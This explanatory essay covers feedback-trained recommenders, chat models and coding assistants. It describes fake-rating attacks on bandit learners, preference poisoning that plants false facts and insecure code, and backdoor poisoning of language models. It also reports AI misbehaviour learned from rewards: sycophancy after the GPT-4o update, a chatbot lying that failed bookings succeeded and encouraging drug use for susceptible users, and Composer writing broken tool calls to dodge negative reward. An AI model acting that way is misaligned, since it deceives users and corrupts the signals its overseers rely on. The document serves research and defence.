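*Practical Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits via Fake Data Injection* (Zeng, He and colleagues, 2025) analyses an attacker who can't change real ratings but can add fake ones, within the permitted range, for any item at any time. The learner treats the fake ratings as real. The attacker wants the learner to show one chosen item in nearly every round, even if that item is the worst.

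Earlier research gave the attacker different powers. *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (2018) presented the first attack on UCB and on a mostly greedy learner that sometimes picks an item at random. The attacker saw each real reward and changed it before it reached the learner. *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on UCB Bandits* (2020) reduced the total change needed over T rounds to the order of √(log T) and proved the first lower bound on it. *Action-Manipulation Attacks Against Stochastic Bandits* (Liu and Lai, 2020) studied a variant in which the attacker changed the learner's choice of item instead.

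Zeng and colleagues consider the standard version, in which the attacker alters rewards, unrealistic for three reasons. Someone promoting a restaurant cannot rewrite the reviews of thousands of real customers. The attacker could often change a reward by any amount, although a rating of −50 on a five-star scale would be easy to spot. And the attacker could affect only the item that the learner had just shown, whereas a fake account can usually review anything.

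In the new attack, the number of fake ratings grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds. The attacker waits until an item has enough real ratings, then adds enough fake low ones to push its average well below that of the chosen item. The table shows this attack on the invented example, calculated with the paper's safety margin and on the assumption that the learner already knows the rival's average precisely. The middle column gives the smallest batch of fake ratings that works according to the UCB formula if the attacker adds them after ten ratings and both items' real averages stay fixed.

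| Rounds for which the item stays hidden | Zeros needed after ten real ratings | Zeros under the recipe |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 81 | 462 |
| 1 million | 135 | 692 |
| 100 million | 179 | 922 |

The recipe needs more zeros because it waits for several hundred real ratings and allows for chance. In both columns, hiding the item for a hundred times as long takes only slightly more zeros. Under UCB, attackers must add more zeros later to hide an item forever, but one batch can hide it for a million rounds.

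If a large batch of fake ratings would attract attention, the attacker can split it into small ones with pauses between them. Zeng and colleagues prove a guarantee of the same order for the split attack. The attacker can also mix other ratings in with the zeros, which looks more natural but requires more fake ratings.

The main experiment tested whether fake ratings could make UCB recommend the least popular of ten films from MovieLens, a public collection of film ratings. After a million rounds, UCB had chosen that film 99.68% of the time under both versions of the attack. When the same number of fake ratings arrived at random times, UCB chose it 0.02% of the time. Random timing probably failed because popular films had already collected so many real ratings that a few hundred fakes hardly mattered. In a second test, an average of about 18 fake ratings was enough to steer Thompson sampling,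 a partly random learner, to the attacker's target. That small number is less alarming given that the ratings in that test had a tenth of the noise assumed for the films.

The mathematical guarantee is also narrower than the results suggest. Its main assumption is that the fake ratings are far below the chosen item's true average. With the film experiment's settings, they would have to be about 5.7 points below it, which is impossible on a scale from 0 to 1. Zeng and colleagues note that a weaker condition, checked at the moment of the attack, is enough in practice, and report that the attack was feasible in all their film tests.

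They also list several limits of their model. The learner has no defences, such as filters or audits, and the attacker runs no risk of detection. The model treats all users alike, while real recommenders use each person's history and the behaviour of similar people. An attack on a personalised recommender might need fake accounts that resemble the people it is meant to reach.

### Learners that tolerate some corruption

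One defence is to change the learning algorithm. *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* (2018) describes a learner for two items whose regret without an attack is of the order of log T / Δ, where Δ is the difference between their averages. If an attacker corrupts the ratings by a total amount C, the bound becomes

C · log(T/δ) / Δ,

where δ is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails. In the invented example Δ is 0.1. Counting each of the 135 zeros as one unit of corruption, and setting δ to 5%, the bound for a million rounds is about 23,000 lost likes, leaving out constants. If the same zeros make UCB show the rival throughout, it loses about 100,000. Over 100 million rounds, the bound is about 38,000 for 179 zeros, compared with a loss of ten million.

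Corruption still increases the robust learner's regret, and some of that increase is unavoidable. A learner that performs very well without attacks can't try the worse item more than about log T / Δ² times, or roughly 1,400 times in a million rounds. All its data on that item come from those trials, so an attacker can mislead it by corrupting only those few. The 2018 paper uses this argument to show that regret has to grow with C.

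Operators also don't know how much corruption to expect. Liu and Lai's defence requires an upper limit on the total attack, and its regret grows with that limit once the limit exceeds log T. If the operator sets the limit too low, the guarantee doesn't apply. *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (2019) removes the need to know the amount. The most cautious option is an algorithm that assumes all rewards could come from an adversary, but its regret typically grows like √T instead of log T. Over a million rounds, that is 1,000 instead of about 14, ignoring constants.

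None of these papers fully resolves the problem of fake accounts. According to Zeng and colleagues, research on corrupted feedback usually assumes that the attacker can't see the learner's choice before tampering. An attacker who watches the recommendations and times fake ratings in response is harder to defend against.

### The price of forced exploration

Like the lender and the payments system with their audit samples, the recommender can set aside some displays for items it would not otherwise choose. Suppose it picks one of the two items in the example at random in 1% of rounds. The better item then gets about 5,000 real ratings per million rounds, even when it looks worse. To hold the item's average below 0.5, the attacker needs one zero for every five real ratings, or 1,000 zeros per million rounds and 100,000 per hundred million.

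This means the number of fake ratings the attacker needs keeps growing instead of staying nearly fixed. The operator also keeps losing likes, since in quiet times the rival takes up 5,000 displays per million and earns 500 fewer likes than the better item would have. Bandit theorists usually let exploration decline over time to avoid this loss, but that makes the attack easy again. In the analysis by Zeng and colleagues, the number of fake ratings needed grows with the total amount of random exploration after the attack, so the same exploration that loses likes in quiet times protects the system from attack.

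Real ratings that the recommender did not prompt have the same effect without this loss. If people find a video through a search or a friend's link and rate it, their ratings dilute the fake ones. Zeng and colleagues show that a steady flow of such ratings can force the attacker to keep spending resources on the attack. The operator still has to check these ratings, because fake accounts can use search too.

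Random exploration is harder with billions of videos. If 1% of displays were spread evenly over a billion videos, each would get one display in every 100 billion. Su and colleagues therefore reserved places in the feed for new and little-watched videos that resembled what a user had watched. To measure the effect, they split the users and the videos into separate groups, because a video that one group discovered would otherwise become popular in the other group too. Over three months, the reserved places raised the number of videos that went on to reach 10,000 positive reactions by 48%, and the number that reached ten million by 54%. These counts exclude reactions from the exploration stage, so the increase didn't come from reactions in the reserved places themselves.

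In another test, the researchers hid a random part of the catalogue from some users and found that fewer of them were satisfied. They infer that a larger stock of discovered videos benefits users in the long run. But they warn that showing uncertain videos often reduces engagement at first, so an operator who judged exploration by an ordinary short test might well abandon it.

This kind of exploration protects new videos better than established ones. Once a video had received a certain number of positive reactions, it no longer qualified for a reserved place, so a popular video that fake ratings later pushed down would get no help. Reserved places also guarantee a promoter an audience for each new upload, and the promoter could then add a few fake likes. An operator could better protect established videos by occasionally showing those whose ratings have fallen suddenly.

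### Weights that enlarge a fake like

If the recommender records how likely it was to show each item, the operator can correct for unequal exposure with inverse-propensity weighting. But as in the payment audit, the weights can also magnify false records. A false record for an item with a 0.5% chance of display gets a weight of 200.

Suppose that in 10,000 rounds such an item gets 50 real ratings, 20 of them likes. The weighted estimate is 20 × 200 / 10,000, or 0.4, which is correct. If a promoter adds fake likes without increasing the number of rounds, each one raises the estimate by 0.02, and 11 of them lift it above 0.6. With an ordinary average, the promoter would need 26. Fake zeros don't change the weighted estimate, because zero times 200 is zero. Plain weighting therefore magnifies fake praise but not fake criticism. Dividing by the sum of the weights would remove this difference.

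The operator can remove most of the promoter's advantage by counting a rating only if it matches a recorded display to the same account. A fake account would then have to visit about 200 times before it could rate the item once. These visits would also count as rounds, so the promoter would again need 26 likes, which would take about 5,200 visits, a third of all traffic. The rule also discards genuine ratings that people leave after a search, and those ratings help dilute fake criticism. The operator could store them separately and use them as a check.

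Weighting can't fix every problem that people attribute to feedback loops. *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference* (2022) tested a causal correction in simulations. The correction stopped users' recommendations from becoming more alike when the feedback loop was the cause, but made them more alike in a setting where the loop was not the cause.

### Fake engagement on real platforms

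The attacks described above were simulated, and there is little public evidence of how much fake engagement changes what large platforms recommend. Antipov (2026), in *Миллион забаненных ботов в день, а толку ноль*, a Russian news article about TikTok's reports, writes that TikTok removes fake likes and spam by the billion, but that almost no precise data exist on the effects of influence operations. The number of deleted likes is a poor substitute for such data because it includes only the fakes that TikTok detected and doesn't show whether they had already changed anyone's feed.

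The sleep-reminder experiment offers some indirect evidence that a burst of fake likes might have lasting effects if it won a video extra displays. In the experiment, a slight, temporary boost was followed by changes in users' feeds that lasted for weeks. But the platform itself supplied that boost, and real people reacted to it. An attacker would first have to get past the platform's filters, and real viewers might then ignore the video.

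Deleting fake ratings later repairs only part of the damage. In the example with ten zeros, a greedy learner that recalculates its averages after the deletion restores the better item's average to 0.6 and shows it again. If a neural network has already trained on the zeros, the operator may have to retrain it from an earlier version. In both cases, the system still lacks the real ratings the item would have collected while it was hidden.

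## Chat models trained on their users' ratings

A recommender picks from items that other people made, while a chat model writes every reply. The number of possible replies is practically unlimited, but users can rate only the few that the model gives them. Many chat services put thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each reply, and providers can use the ratings to compare versions of a model and to train the next one.

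### From a thumbs-up to a new model

After a language model has learned to predict text, its provider usually fine-tunes it on examples of good answers, then uses preference tuning to make the replies that people prefer more likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes this process for ChatGPT. The model writes replies to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

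One way to turn users' ratings into such a signal is a reward model, a second model that predicts how a user would react to a reply. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe one that they built at Meta from "love reactions", the hearts that users can add to a reply from the company's chatbot. From the conversation and the reply, it estimates the probability of a heart. It can score any reply, including ones that no user has seen, so most of the scores used in training are predictions used in place of missing reactions, much like pseudo-labels.

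Other methods skip the reward model. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) needs only single replies marked good or bad, which suits thumbs ratings. For each rated reply it tries to reduce

1 − σ(f · β · [r − z]).

Here f is +1 for a thumbs-up and −1 for a thumbs-down, β is a constant, and σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The term r is the logarithm of the factor by which the reply's probability has changed since tuning began, and z measures how far the model's replies have drifted overall. At the start, r and z are zero and the loss is 0.5. With β at 0.1 and z still at zero, doubling the reply's probability lowers the loss to 0.48 if the reply got a thumbs-up and raises it to 0.52 if it got a thumbs-down. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) works similarly but needs pairs of replies to the same prompt, with one marked as better.

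### Who rates, and what they rate

Few users give ratings. At Meta, users gave a heart to about 0.1% of the chatbot's replies. These hearts were concentrated in conversations about companionship, recommendations and personal writing, and users often added one to end a chat warmly. A model trained on hearts therefore learns mostly from users who are expressing affection.

Han and colleagues also treated every reply without a heart as a negative example, although most satisfied users presumably didn't react either. Hearts were so rare that they raised the share of replies with hearts to 10% of the training data. Each heart then counted about a hundred times as much, relative to an unmarked reply, as it would have in the raw traffic.

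Where people can also give a thumbs-down, complaints may dominate. Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, cite a deployed system where 34% of ratings were positive but, by their estimate, 83% of replies were satisfactory. For both figures to be right, dissatisfied users would have to rate about 9.5 times as often as satisfied ones. The 83% estimate comes from their own earlier publication.

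Inverse-propensity weighting does not work here because whether a user rates a reply depends on how good the reply seemed, which is what the operator wants to find out. Suppose 10,000 replies receive 34 thumbs-up and 66 thumbs-down. If satisfied and dissatisfied users are equally likely to rate, 34% of the replies were good, but if dissatisfied users are 9.5 times as likely to rate, 83% were good, and the operator cannot tell from the ratings which is true.

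Morandi and Viswanathan group conversations by topic and add rough outside knowledge of how often satisfied and dissatisfied users respond. With that knowledge, their estimates were off by 4 to 13 percentage points, compared with 25 to 43 for a plain average. Without it, even their more elaborate models were off by 22 to 33 points. They used simulated feedback and treated another model's scores as the truth, so the test supports their account of the problem more strongly than their solution.

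Even if every user rated every reply, nobody could rate a reply that the model never gave. If a model always answers a question about a failing business plan with encouragement, its ratings can't show whether users would have valued a frank warning more. Alternatives appear only because the model's words are sampled partly at random. A provider can get more of them by generating several replies to the same prompt, but they all reflect the model's existing tendencies.

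### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

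OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. The second, published on 2 May, said the update had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changed how memory was used and incorporated fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believed that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It also believed that users' ratings had probably amplified the shift, because they sometimes favour agreeable replies.

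Neither account gives the weights, but an invented example shows how an extra signal can change which reply training favours. Suppose a frank reply scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on predicted ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. Training favours the frank reply if ratings have less than half the weight of the primary signal, and the flattering one if they have more.

OpenAI's checks before release missed the problem. Its offline evaluations generally looked good, but none of those it used to decide on a release measured sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree. In a live comparison, the small group of users who received the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive signals from users.

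That live comparison looked at thumbs ratings, among other measures. If ratings favour agreeable replies, they do so in both training and testing, so the test could hardly have exposed this fault. GPT-6 Astra made a similar mistake in the courier simulation when it checked its models against the same incomplete labels used to train them.

Honest users pushed the model in the wrong direction just by clicking on replies they liked. No attacker was involved, and neither account mentions false ratings. After the rollback, OpenAI said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction, test for sycophancy before release, and let behaviour problems block a launch even when live comparisons look good.

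It is unclear how new the use of ratings was. The first account describes thumbs ratings as a regular part of training, while the second says this update added them. According to the commentary *GPT 4o sycophancy post mortem*, Ryan Lowe, formerly of OpenAI, thought this update was the first to use such a reward and considered any use of thumbs-up data risky.

### What hearts taught Meta's chatbot

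Han and colleagues trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with the same rewards for helpfulness and safety but different weights on predicted hearts. They randomly assigned real users to the versions, with at least a million prompts for each.

| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts received | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
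| 0 | – | – | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +10% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase amounts to 28 more hearts per 100,000 replies. According to the paper's summary, the method maintained helpfulness and safety, but the paper's figures show that helpfulness fell considerably in the version with the 28% gain. Safety scores also declined.

The farewells are a direct result of selection. Users tended to add hearts at the end of a chat, so replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to receive a heart. The model learned when people react as well as what they like, and it began saying goodbye when nobody was leaving. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original. Han and colleagues call this reward hacking, meaning that a model raises its score without doing what the score was supposed to measure.

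Choosing a different signal might not have helped. The researchers preferred hearts to thumbs-up ratings partly because hearts were more strongly associated with users returning in their second week. But people who like a chatbot may both add more hearts and return more often, so the association doesn't show that earning more hearts makes users return.

### Learning which users are easy to please

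Five months before the GPT-4o update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested how far training on ratings could change a model's behavior (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024). They repeatedly applied KTO to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, using thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, a user asked a chatbot therapist about a harmful habit. In another, a chatbot tried to book a trip for a user who couldn't see that the booking tool had failed.

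When all the simulated users rewarded bad behaviour, the model learned it within a few rounds. It encouraged drug use and claimed that failed bookings had succeeded. Even when only 2% of the users in the therapy setting rewarded encouragement of harmful habits, the model learned to recognise those users from their background descriptions. It encouraged their habits and gave everyone else proper advice.

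Suppose 1,000 users all rate the replies they get, and 20 of them like only encouragement while the other 980 like only careful advice.

| What the model does | Thumbs-up | Thumbs-down |
|---|---|---|
| Gives everyone careful advice | 980 | 20 |
| Encourages everyone | 20 | 980 |
| Encourages the 20 and advises the rest | 1,000 | 0 |

The third policy harms the most vulnerable users and gets the highest ratings. An operator would see approval rise from 98% to 100% and might consider this a modest improvement. The policy works like a backdoor that is triggered by a certain kind of user, although nobody planted it.

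Standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity didn't detect the change. When such users made up 2% of the users in training, the model scored about the same afterwards as before. Adding safety examples improved the benchmark scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when those examples made up three-quarters of the training data.

Williams and colleagues also used another model to remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but in the booking setting the chat model learned a subtler form of manipulation, steering users away from making a booking instead of lying about it. The filter had changed which kinds of manipulation reached the training set, and the chat model learned one that the filter missed.

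Language models played all the users, so these experiments show what training can produce but not how often it does so. In the main version, the descriptions of susceptible users also suggested they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Williams and colleagues report that the result holds without such an explicit hint, and found similar harmful behaviour in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. Real users may still give weaker or less consistent clues that they are susceptible.

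There is some similar evidence from real users. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied conversations with Anthropic's Claude in which the model might distort a user's beliefs, make moral judgements for them or take over personal decisions. Among more than 500,000 rated interactions, those with a moderate or severe potential for such harm had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. A reward based on ratings could therefore favour such interactions.

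These conversations are rare. In a separate sample of ordinary traffic, the most common severe type, severe potential for distorting beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. Sharma and colleagues warn that rated conversations differ from ordinary ones and may over-represent problems. The share of rated conversations with potential for harm rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers couldn't tell how much of the rise came from a change in who gave ratings.

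### Teaching a model a false fact with ratings alone

Users who rate honestly can thus mislead a model without meaning to. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, MIT, 2025, revised 2026) examines what a dishonest user could achieve. The attacker has an ordinary account and can only write prompts and rate replies. Earlier studies of preference poisoning typically assumed that the attacker could also write the replies in the training data.

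Users can rate only what the model produces, so the attacker writes prompts that make the model produce a chosen false statement some of the time, and gives a thumbs-up only when it does. If the statement appears with probability p, the attacker can reward it in a share p of attempts, and each reward can raise its probability only in proportion to 1 − p. In a simple mathematical model with two possible replies, the average effect of an attempt is proportional to p(1 − p). That product is 0.25 when p is 50% and about 0.01 when p is 1% or 99%. In the study, the attacker's prompts made the models produce the false statement between 43% and 68% of the time.

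Hillel and colleagues used KTO to train Zephyr-7B-beta, an open model with seven billion parameters, on a mix of such examples and ordinary preference data. They then asked the model questions without the attacker's instructions. In the multiple-choice tests, it chose between a true answer and a false one.

| Test | Poisoned examples | False or insecure answers afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Invented animal, multiple choice (5% before) | 200 among 2,000 | 51% to 65% |
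| False financial news, multiple choice (34% before) | 200 among 2,000 | 81% |
| False financial news, multiple choice (34% before) | 100, plus 10,000 clean | 73% |
| Insecure code, multiple choice | 200 among 2,000 | 53% |
| Insecure code, open-ended | 200 among 2,000 | 60% |
| Invented animal or false news, open-ended | up to 2,000 among 5,000 | mostly unchanged |
| Preliminary open-ended test | 5,000 among 10,000 | 16% |

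The model's score on a short test of general knowledge hardly changed, so an operator who checked only this score would have missed the attack. The insecure code left out a check that protects encrypted connections but still worked, so the fault is easy to overlook.

Guessing between two answers on the multiple-choice tests gives 50%, so a rise from 5% to 51% means that the model went from nearly always rejecting the false claim to choosing it about half the time. That is a large change, but well short of consistently accepting the claim. Only the false-news results and the 65% result, which required the attacker to include the later test question in the poisoned prompts, are clearly above chance. The news test also started from 34%, so the model was already unreliable on that subject.

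The attack mostly failed on open questions, the kind people usually ask a chatbot, except in the case of insecure code. The model went back to its original answers about the animal and the news even when 40% of the training examples were poisoned. Hillel and colleagues suggest that shifting a model towards something it can already do is easier than teaching it a new fact. If so, the main danger to a large service is that false ratings will strengthen bad behaviour the model already shows.

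The training data were also simulated, not collected from a live service, and included bad ratings for the truthful replies as well as good ratings for the false ones. Both models in the training experiments, Zephyr and a Qwen model used as a cross-check, had about seven billion parameters. GPT-5 was tested only for whether the prompts could elicit the false statement, and was not retrained.

With DPO, the figures were only 11% for multiple choice and 5% for open-ended answers. These effects are much smaller than those of KTO, though Hillel and colleagues call them comparable. The results show that the weakness isn't limited to one training method, but its size seems to depend heavily on the details of training.

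### Why honest ratings may not dilute false ones

In the false-news test, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share, so even millions of honest ratings may not drown out a few hundred false ones. Hillel and colleagues hypothesize that the honest ratings don't cancel the attack because most of them concern other subjects and push the model in unrelated directions, while the poisoned examples all push it in the same direction on the same question.

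Suppose a model chooses a false claim 5% of the time, and each poisoned example multiplies the odds of that choice by 1.03. A hundred poisoned examples would multiply the odds by about 19, raising the probability to 50%. Adding 10,000 honest ratings of recipes and holiday plans would not change that probability, but a hundred honest ratings of the same question would return it to 5% if each divided the odds by 1.03.

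In a recommender that averages ratings, every honest rating of a film counts directly against the fake ratings of that film. For a chat model, the honest ratings that matter are those of closely related replies, and on an obscure subject there may be hardly any. If users rate 0.1% of replies, a subject that comes up 10,000 times yields about ten honest ratings, so 100 false ones would outnumber them ten to one. SpamBayes had the same weakness with rare words.

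Larger experiments on a related attack support the view that the number of poisoned examples matters. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and tried to plant a backdoor that would make them write gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250, even though the largest models saw over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The number of poisoned examples also mattered most when the researchers fine-tuned existing models, including Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

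Those attackers could write the training examples themselves, which a user with a thumbs-up button can't do. A trigger phrase is also an extreme case of a subject without honest data, because no clean document contains it. In one of the experiments, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor, so honest data may weaken an attack over time even if they don't dilute it at first.

Other work makes preference poisoning look harder. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) points out that preferences affect the final model less directly than numerical rewards do, which makes the effect of an attack harder to predict. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) cites a 2025 proof that an attacker who adds new preference data may need a large amount of it. It also cites a later attack that needs to reverse only a small, carefully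 chosen set of existing preferences. The proof is more relevant here because an ordinary user can add ratings but can't reverse other people's.

The attack also depends on how the provider samples ratings. It survives dilution if the provider trains on every rating. If the provider instead draws 1,000 examples at random from the 10,100 in the false-news test, only about ten poisoned ones remain, because their number now depends on their share of all the ratings. A provider that deliberately over-represents rare ratings, as Meta did with hearts, gives up part of the protection that random sampling provides.

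### What providers say about filtering

Providers have published little about how they deal with false ratings. Han and colleagues give one of the few concrete accounts. Their reward model penalised justified refusals, because users rarely add a heart when a chatbot declines a request. They tried to remove such examples with a small safety classifier, but this helped only marginally. In the end they did no major filtering and relied on a separate safety reward to balance the adversarial examples left in the data.

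A safety reward can counteract ratings that favour dangerous replies, but it isn't designed to penalise a harmless-looking falsehood about an animal or a share price. The heart-based reward model wouldn't catch it either, since Han and colleagues found it was poor at telling factual replies from false ones.

OpenAI's two accounts describe changes to rewards, tests and release decisions, but no check for false ratings. OpenAI may have such checks without mentioning them, since a company has good reason to keep them secret. Hillel and colleagues acknowledge that commercial systems may have safeguards they couldn't evaluate, and say they contacted major providers about the attack.

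Providers can also rely less on ratings. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) notes that when a fixed rule scores the replies, for example by checking the answer to a calculation, there are no preference labels for an outsider to poison. This works only where a rule can test whether an answer is good, which is often possible for coding assistants but not for replies to someone in distress.

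For other conversations, a provider could use an audit sample. Paid reviewers would judge randomly chosen replies, whether or not users had rated them, as far as users' privacy allows. This would remove the bias that comes from which users give ratings and which replies they rate, but not the bias that comes from replies the model never gives. An audit sample would also cost less here than in lending or payments, because it puts no money at risk.

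Auditing the ratings themselves is less promising against a small attack, because the chance of detecting it depends on the share of ratings that are false, while the damage may depend mainly on their number. If 100 of 10,100 ratings are false, checking 300 at random gives a 95% chance of finding at least one. If 100 of a million are false, the same check has a 3% chance, and the provider would have to check about 30,000 ratings to reach 95%.

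Providers would do better to look for clusters, as He and Loh did with payments to the same recipient. A hundred thumbs-up for the same unusual claim should stand out, especially if they come from a few accounts. A limit per account, like the one for payments, would stop the lone user in the MIT study, though an organised group could easily get around it.

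## Coding assistants updated several times a day

Most chat users never rate a reply, but programmers react to a coding assistant as they work by keeping the suggested code, deleting it or asking for something else. Cursor, a code editor from Anysphere, uses these reactions to retrain its models several times a day. This is unusual, since according to *The Verification Horizon* (2026), developers of coding agents still mostly extract feedback from old logs and use it in a later round of training.

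The main accounts of Cursor's two systems are posts by its own employees, which give the company's figures without sample sizes or margins of error. The posts are still valuable because they describe failures in which the model exploited the way Cursor selected training data, with no outsider involved.

### A model that learns when to show nothing

Cursor Tab predicts a programmer's next edit. It runs whenever someone types a character or moves the cursor, and it handles more than 400 million requests a day, according to Jain's *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (2025). If the model is confident enough, the editor shows the prediction, and the programmer can accept it by pressing Tab. Cursor sees reactions only to the suggestions it shows, so the feedback is one-sided, as with spam filters.

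Wrong suggestions are distracting, so the model also has to learn when to show nothing. GitHub Copilot, a rival assistant, used a separate small model for this in 2022. That model calculated a score from 11 features, such as the programming language, and Copilot showed nothing if the score was below 15%. Cursor instead trained Tab itself with reinforcement learning, which makes high-reward actions more likely.

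In Jain's simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the programmer would accept with probability p, the expected reward for showing the suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25,

so showing it pays only if p is above 25%. In general, with a reward of a for acceptance and −b for rejection, the threshold is b/(a + b), and Cursor can set it wherever it likes. The real reward also takes account of the suggestion's size and of possible further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

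The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, with a 28% higher acceptance rate. If 28% is a relative increase, programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 is 1.01), and nearly all of the reduction was in rejected ones. That is an improvement, but the acceptance rate still counts code that programmers accept and then delete. For Copilot's completions, GitHub's *The road to better completions* reports a 12% higher acceptance rate and 20% more characters that programmers both accepted and kept, a measure that excludes deleted code.

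Cursor can't observe whether a programmer would have accepted a suggestion that Tab withheld. Suppose that Tab shows a suggestion in a share q of situations of some kind. In the same simple model of training as for false chat ratings, the average push towards showing more is proportional to

q(1 − q)(p − 0.25).

The push is weak when Tab rarely shows such suggestions and disappears when Tab never shows them. If Tab stops making suggestions for a new programming library because its early ones were bad, it may therefore take a long time to detect that its suggestions would now be useful.

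Programmers keep typing when Tab shows nothing, so Cursor could compare their code with the withheld suggestion. Jain doesn't mention such a check, which would miss useful suggestions that differ from what the programmer wrote. GitHub uses a large reasoning model to grade Copilot's next-edit suggestions on unlabelled code. This works for suggestions that nobody has seen, but it replaces the programmer's reaction with the model's grade.

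### Why old reactions lose their value

The training method, called a policy gradient, relies on the formula

gradient of average reward = E[reward × gradient of log π(action | situation)],

where π is the probability that the model takes the action. The average has to run over actions of the model that is being trained. After a single update, all the recorded actions come from an earlier version.

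For each update, Cursor releases the new version and collects new reactions, which takes 1.5 to 2 hours. At 400 million requests a day, that is about 25 to 33 million requests, though many don't lead to a visible suggestion. Cursor could in principle reweight the old records instead, as in the off-policy evaluation described earlier, but a few heavily weighted reactions would dominate the result where the old and new versions behave very differently. Collecting new reactions solves the problem of outdated actions, but it provides no reactions to suggestions that the current version withholds.

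### From use to a new Composer in five hours

Composer is Cursor's coding agent, which reads files, runs commands and edits code to carry out a request. Its developers train it mainly in simulated coding environments. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (March 2026), Jackson, Trapani and colleagues argue that a computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it. They therefore added training on real use.

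Each cycle takes about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens (short pieces of text) from users' interactions with the current version, turns their reactions into rewards and adjusts the model's weights. It then tests the new version and releases it if there are no significant regressions. One test, CursorBench, consists of tasks from the coding sessions of Cursor's own engineers. The short cycle is possible because users usually react within an hour of a suggested edit.

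Cursor ran A/B tests of Composer 1.5, giving different versions to different users. With the new training, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and the response delay fell by 10.3%.

The first of these measures also has a selection problem, at least if it is calculated as a share of the edits made. Suppose a model gets 60 easy requests, where 90% of its edits survive, and 40 hard ones, where 50% survive. If it edits the code every time, 74 of 100 edits survive. If it makes no edit on the hard requests, 54 of 60 survive, and the rate rises from 74% to 90% although users get less done. Jackson and colleagues don't report how often the compared versions made edits, so the 2.28% is hard to interpret.

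### Broken tool calls

Composer acts by writing tool calls, which are structured commands, such as one to read a file. An invalid call doesn't run. Cursor originally discarded examples with invalid calls from the training data. Composer then learned to write invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, because it never received a negative reward for them.

A hypothetical case shows why discarding the examples had this effect. Composer gets 100 easy tasks, of which it can solve 90%, and 100 hard ones, of which it can solve 20%. A success earns +1 and a failure −1. The last three columns give the average reward under different ways of handling broken calls.

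| What the model does | Tasks solved | Discarded | Scored 0 | Scored −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tries every task | 110 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Breaks its call on every hard task | 90 | 0.80 | 0.40 | −0.10 |

When broken calls are discarded, the average reward rises from 0.10 to 0.80 while the assistant solves 20 fewer tasks for users. This can happen without the model planning it. Real attempts at a hard task earn −0.6 on average, so training makes them less likely. Because the probabilities of all actions add up to one, actions that never get a score, such as broken calls, become more likely. On easy tasks, real attempts earn 0.8 on average, so training makes broken calls rarer.

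Cursor fixed the problem by including broken calls as negative examples. The size of the penalty matters, although Jackson and colleagues don't give it. In the example, a broken call scored at −0.5 would still do better on average than an honest attempt at a hard task, so the penalty should be at least as large as the one for a failure. Unlike a bank that blocks a payment, Cursor already knew the outcome, because a call that can't run has failed. It only had to stop discarding those records.

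The best independent evidence for this mechanism comes from Zhou, Mang and colleagues (2026), in *EasyPPO*, who studied answers that run into a length limit. Developers often drop these truncated answers from training because their rewards are noisy. In the method that Zhou and colleagues studied, a second network called the critic predicts the average reward for each prompt, and training reinforces answers that do better than predicted. They proved that, with an accurate critic, dropping truncated answers from the training of both networks changes the goal from average reward to

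E[reward | the answer was finished].

If truncated answers are dropped from training, the model can raise its score by letting its worse answers run over the limit. In an experiment with a nine-billion-parameter model and 200 programming problems, the reward for finished answers rose, but the share of truncated answers approached 100% and the overall reward stayed low. When all the answers were kept, the reward collapsed repeatedly. Dropping truncated answers from the main model's updates but keeping them for the critic worked best of the three options. The critic's predictions then included the poor results of truncated answers, so finishing an answer usually looked better than average. Truncation still spiked late in training.

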